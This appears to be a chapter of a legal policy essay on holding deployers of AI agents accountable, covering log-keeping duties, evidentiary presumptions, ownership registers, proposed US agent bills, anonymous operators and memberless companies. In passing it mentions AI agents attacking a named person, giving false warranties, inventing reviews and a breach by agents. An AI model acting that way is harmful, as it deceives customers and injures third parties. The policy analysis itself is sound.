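California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, allows a test outside the laboratory. Developers, who alone hold the necessary data, could compare the approval settings of businesses in California and other states before and after that date. A null result would prove little about the effect of stronger rules, since few shopkeepers are likely to have heard of the defence that AB 316 abolished.

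## Duties to keep records and to name a responsible human

Deployers and developers hold the data on how people supervise agents, so researchers, claimants and prosecutors all have trouble getting it. Under any doctrine, a claimant or prosecutor must identify and locate the person who ran the agent and show what that person saw, or could have seen, of its behaviour.

Deployers can easily hide both facts. The camera firm's owner did so partly by accident, by saving no conversations. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh never gave a name. A legislature could require deployers to keep records and name a responsible person for each agent. Governments have long imposed similar duties on companies, with mixed results.

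### The European duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on deployers of "high-risk" systems. The label covers systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under *Article 26* (European Commission), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system as its instructions describe. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months.

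Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The preamble cites late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected. Systems already on the market by those dates mostly stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so firms that want to avoid the duties have some reason to buy early.

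An agent that sorts job applications would be high-risk, but one that sells cameras would not. Even if the duty did cover the camera firm, six months might be too short. A buyer who was promised a year's warranty may learn that it doesn't exist when the camera breaks in the ninth month, and by then the firm could have deleted the conversation. Six months is only a minimum, because the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A safer rule would tie the period to the time victims have to sue, which is six years for most contract claims in England.

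Deployers only have to keep logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the deployer may not control any logs. The Act also requires providers to keep the logs they control, so someone will usually have them, but the victim may have to pursue a second company to get them.

### What courts infer from missing evidence

English courts have held missing evidence against defendants since at least *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the shop refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were the best that would fit the setting unless the goldsmith produced them.

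Unlike the goldsmith, who had the stones, the camera owner never had the records. This difference matters a great deal in American federal courts, where Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules lets a judge tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The rule also covers only information that the party should have preserved for a lawsuit that was under way or that it had reason to expect. It may well apply to an owner who deletes conversations after the first complaint, but not to one who turned recording off on the first day, before anyone had complained, because that owner has not lost any information.

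A duty to create records closes this loophole. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers claimed unpaid wages but could not prove their exact hours because their employer had not kept the legally required accurate records. The US Supreme Court held that they needed only enough evidence for a reasonable estimate, which the employer then had to rebut. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a claim about a ship worker's hearing loss. The company should have measured the noise on board but had not. The court said judges in such a case should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

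If the camera firm had a duty to save its conversations and did not, a buyer who had lost the agent's message could win by relying on their own account of what it said. The firm could hardly object that the account was unreliable, because it had failed to keep the reliable version.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability under which a court would have presumed that a deployer had breached its duty of care if the deployer disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a related presumption for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but it applies mainly to manufacturers. Both presumptions concern evidence that a defendant already has, so neither would have much effect on an owner who never recorded anything.

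### How a presumption changes the deployer's choice

The earlier calculation for the enlarged camera firm showed that a rule requiring knowledge can penalise a firm for looking. A presumption can reverse this effect, but only if it presumes the right fact. Suppose again that an unsupervised agent has a 4% yearly chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, and that $10,000 of supervision cuts the chance to 1%. Saving the conversations costs $1,000 of that, and reading a sample costs the other $9,000.

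Without a presumption, buyers prove the firm knew 10% of the time if it keeps no records, 20% if it keeps records nobody reads, and 90% if it reads a sample of them. Now suppose a statute presumes that a firm without records knew about the false warranties, and that buyers win 80% of their cases against such a firm. A stricter statute would also presume that a firm knows whatever its records plainly show, which would raise the figure for unread records from 20% to 90%.

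| What the firm does | No presumption | Presumption if records are missing | Firm also presumed to know what its records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps no records | $4,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Keeps records and reads none | $9,000 | $9,000 | $37,000 |
| Keeps records and reads a sample | $19,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 |

With no presumption, the firm keeps no records. If the law presumes knowledge only when records are missing, the firm saves every conversation but reads none of them. This helps the buyers, who can use the records in a negligence claim, but the agent is as dangerous as before. Only the stricter statute makes reading the conversations the firm's cheapest choice. The figures are invented, but the middle column illustrates a general risk that a legislature that rewards firms for having records may get records nobody reads.

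Firms would need a chance to rebut the presumption, since some will lose their logs in a fire or to a hacker. The presumption should also apply only in civil cases. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jurors might have thought they had to presume the defendant's intent. A legislature that wants criminal penalties can instead punish the failure to keep records, as British company law does with officers of companies that fail to keep proper accounts.

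### Registers of the people behind companies

Records don't help a victim who doesn't know whose records to ask for. Company law had this problem early, because the public register listed nominees like Philip Croshaw instead of the people who used them.

Since 2016, British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control". Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) includes in this group anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, anyone who can appoint or remove directors, and people who influence key decisions without formally owning anything. The definition overlaps with that of a shadow director, but the company must name these people before anything has gone wrong.

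For years the registrar mostly accepted the names that companies gave it. Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025, with a year to phase them in. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their regular filings by 11 November 2026. Another 11.4% were on the way to compliance or enforcement.

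That is impressive coverage, but an identity check can confirm that a person exists without showing that they make the decisions. Croshaw and Neville Taylor, the sole director of hundreds of failing companies, both used their own names and would have passed. The checks should still make it harder to invent a director or steal someone's identity, and easier to spot a person with a thousand appointments.

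The United States went further, then rolled back its requirements. Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* explains that Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to combat the use of anonymous shell companies for crimes such as money laundering and tax fraud. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, wrote the detailed rules. Its *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required companies to report both their real owners and the individuals who had filed the papers to create them.

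In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies and citizens from reporting beneficial ownership, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* adds that FinCEN will delete what Americans had already reported. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October. They argue that FinCEN has exempted nearly every entity Congress meant to cover, and that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

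This weakens any plan to identify agents by the company that runs them. Under strict liability, a parent company already saves money by moving its agent into a subsidiary with few assets. Several American states do not require a company to name its owners, so a victim of a subsidiary's agent there may never learn that the parent exists.

### Two bills on identifying agents

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, and on 21 July he announced that he was introducing it (Warner 2026). The act would give people the right to send an agent to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Whoever offers or operates the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered.

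CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The draft bill is worded more loosely. It would require the commission to ensure that a request on a user's behalf is "verifiable", and would require NIST, the government's standards institute, to find ways to check an agent's identity and registration. The commission could also let providers register by vouching for themselves, but the commission or a certification body would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days.

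The draft requires real-time records of what an agent does, but it was written to protect the agent's user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* describes it as a consumer-protection measure for online commerce. The user can ask to see the records, and the provider doesn't have to keep any that the user has told the agent to delete. If the camera firm's owner sold through a large platform, the owner would be the protected user and could lawfully have the records of the false warranties deleted. The buyers would have no right to see those records. This is probably an oversight, and a short amendment could fix it by barring deletion once somebody complains.

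A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, focuses on the organisation whose network an agent enters. The bill, announced in Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), would have NIST write standards for listing every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, and cutting off its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs, and that they would be voluntary for most organisations but in effect binding on firms that want federal contracts.

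Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that most organisations now have staff using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. An inventory would help, because a company cannot name the person responsible for an agent it doesn't know exists.

The two bills would work better together, since a network owner can check an agent's identity only if someone has issued it one. But neither settles who pays when a properly identified agent does harm. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can confirm that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a legal registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. The registry would add little for the camera buyers, who know which firm sold them the camera. It would matter more to a company like Hugging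 Face, which announced a break-in five days before OpenAI said whose agents were behind it.

### An anonymous operator with a home computer

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run them. Suppose someone runs such a model at home under a false name, and the agent publishes lies about a stranger. No developer's server holds a log of what the agent did, and a legal presumption based on missing records does not help the victim until they have found a defendant.

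Warner's draft counts people who run their own agents as providers, so this operator would have to register before the agent could use a large platform's connection for agents. But an agent can also log in to an ordinary account through an ordinary browser, much as Perplexity's Assistant did at Amazon, so registration would mostly identify operators who don't mind being found.

The agent still needs accounts and an internet connection, and the companies that supply them may know who the operator is. American plaintiffs can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order those companies to reveal the name. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required such plaintiffs to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to produce evidence for their claim before the name could be revealed. English courts have made comparable disclosure orders since *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974). These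 orders can identify a careless operator, but probably not one who used a throwaway email address and hid the connection.

Identification duties seem to fail for that last group, so compensation would have to come from elsewhere. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which pays people injured by hit-and-run drivers. A similar body could compensate people harmed by agents, but someone would have to fund it, and developers who give their models away earn little from them.

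### Agents that hire agents

Suppose the camera firm's agent hires another business's marketing agent, which hires a third agent to collect reviews, and the third agent invents some. Each deployer can say that its own agent asked only for something lawful. In America and England, people who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, so each handoff may also cut off liability.

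Warner's draft has a sensible rule for part of this. It would bar an agent from passing its authority to another entity's agent without the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties as the first. The camera owner could then no longer claim not to know about the second agent.

Proving what happened further along the chain requires records from everyone involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends an auditable record that runs from the source data to the final effect, with one entry for each handoff between agents. A single missing entry breaks the record. If five businesses each keep a usable entry 90% of the time, independently of one another, the record is complete only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

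A rule about identity would need less evidence. If a deployer's agent gives work to an agent with no identifiable deployer, the law could treat that deployer as the deployer of both. The camera firm could then protect itself by having its agent refuse to deal with anonymous agents, which is much easier than checking how every agent in the chain behaves. The rule could still be unfair to a firm fooled by a false identity, so it should excuse deployers who made a reasonable check.

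### A company with no human members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, worked out how a program might control a company by itself. A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American type of company that is owned by its "members" and takes most of its internal rules from an operating agreement. Someone forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that makes the company follow a particular program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives, it is a legal person that can own money and sign contracts, with no human in charge.

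Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can override such a rule in some states, and that in other states two LLCs could own each other. Other scholars, including Matthew Scherer, doubt that courts would read the statutes this way.

A victim of such a company is better off than a victim of the anonymous operator in one respect, because there is a defendant to sue and its money may be within reach. But there is no officer to disqualify or imprison, and no person whose knowledge a court could examine. The company also has no owner, so a duty to name the owner identifies no one. FinCEN's 2022 rule would at least have recorded the person who filed the company's formation papers, since even a memberless company needs a human to do that, but the cutback removed this requirement for American companies.

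A legislature could require every company to have a human director, as Britain does, or treat the founder as the agent's deployer until another person accepts the role. Nobody can foresee what a program will do years later, but the founder chose to leave it running with nobody in charge and could have appointed a successor or closed the company first.

### Privacy, cost and supervision on paper

Conversations with customers contain addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details, and storing them for six years exposes more data to theft. Data-protection law therefore overrides the European duty to keep logs where the two conflict. Naming people also carries risks. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to company ownership registers, because it interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy.

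These objections concern who may see the information more than whether it should exist. An agent could carry a public registration number, with its operator's name in a register that only a court or regulator could open. That would leave most operators anonymous to strangers. It would not reassure people who distrust the government that keeps the register, such as someone who runs an agent to publish criticism of that government.

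The Treasury's main argument for ending ownership reports was their cost. Secretary Scott Bessent called them a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners", but FinCEN had estimated in 2022 that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Keeping an agent's logs could be similarly cheap if developers turned recording on by default, because a small deployer would then comply by leaving the setting alone. Reading the logs takes more time, so a law could require everyone to keep them but only deployers with more at stake to review them regularly.

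Stopping firms from complying only on paper is harder. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy association IAPP, says that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. It recommends asking instead for the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. But the camera firm could supply all of these for its junior employee, who approves 3,000 messages a shift. A regulator could find out more by using Anthropic's method and planting a false warranty among the messages.
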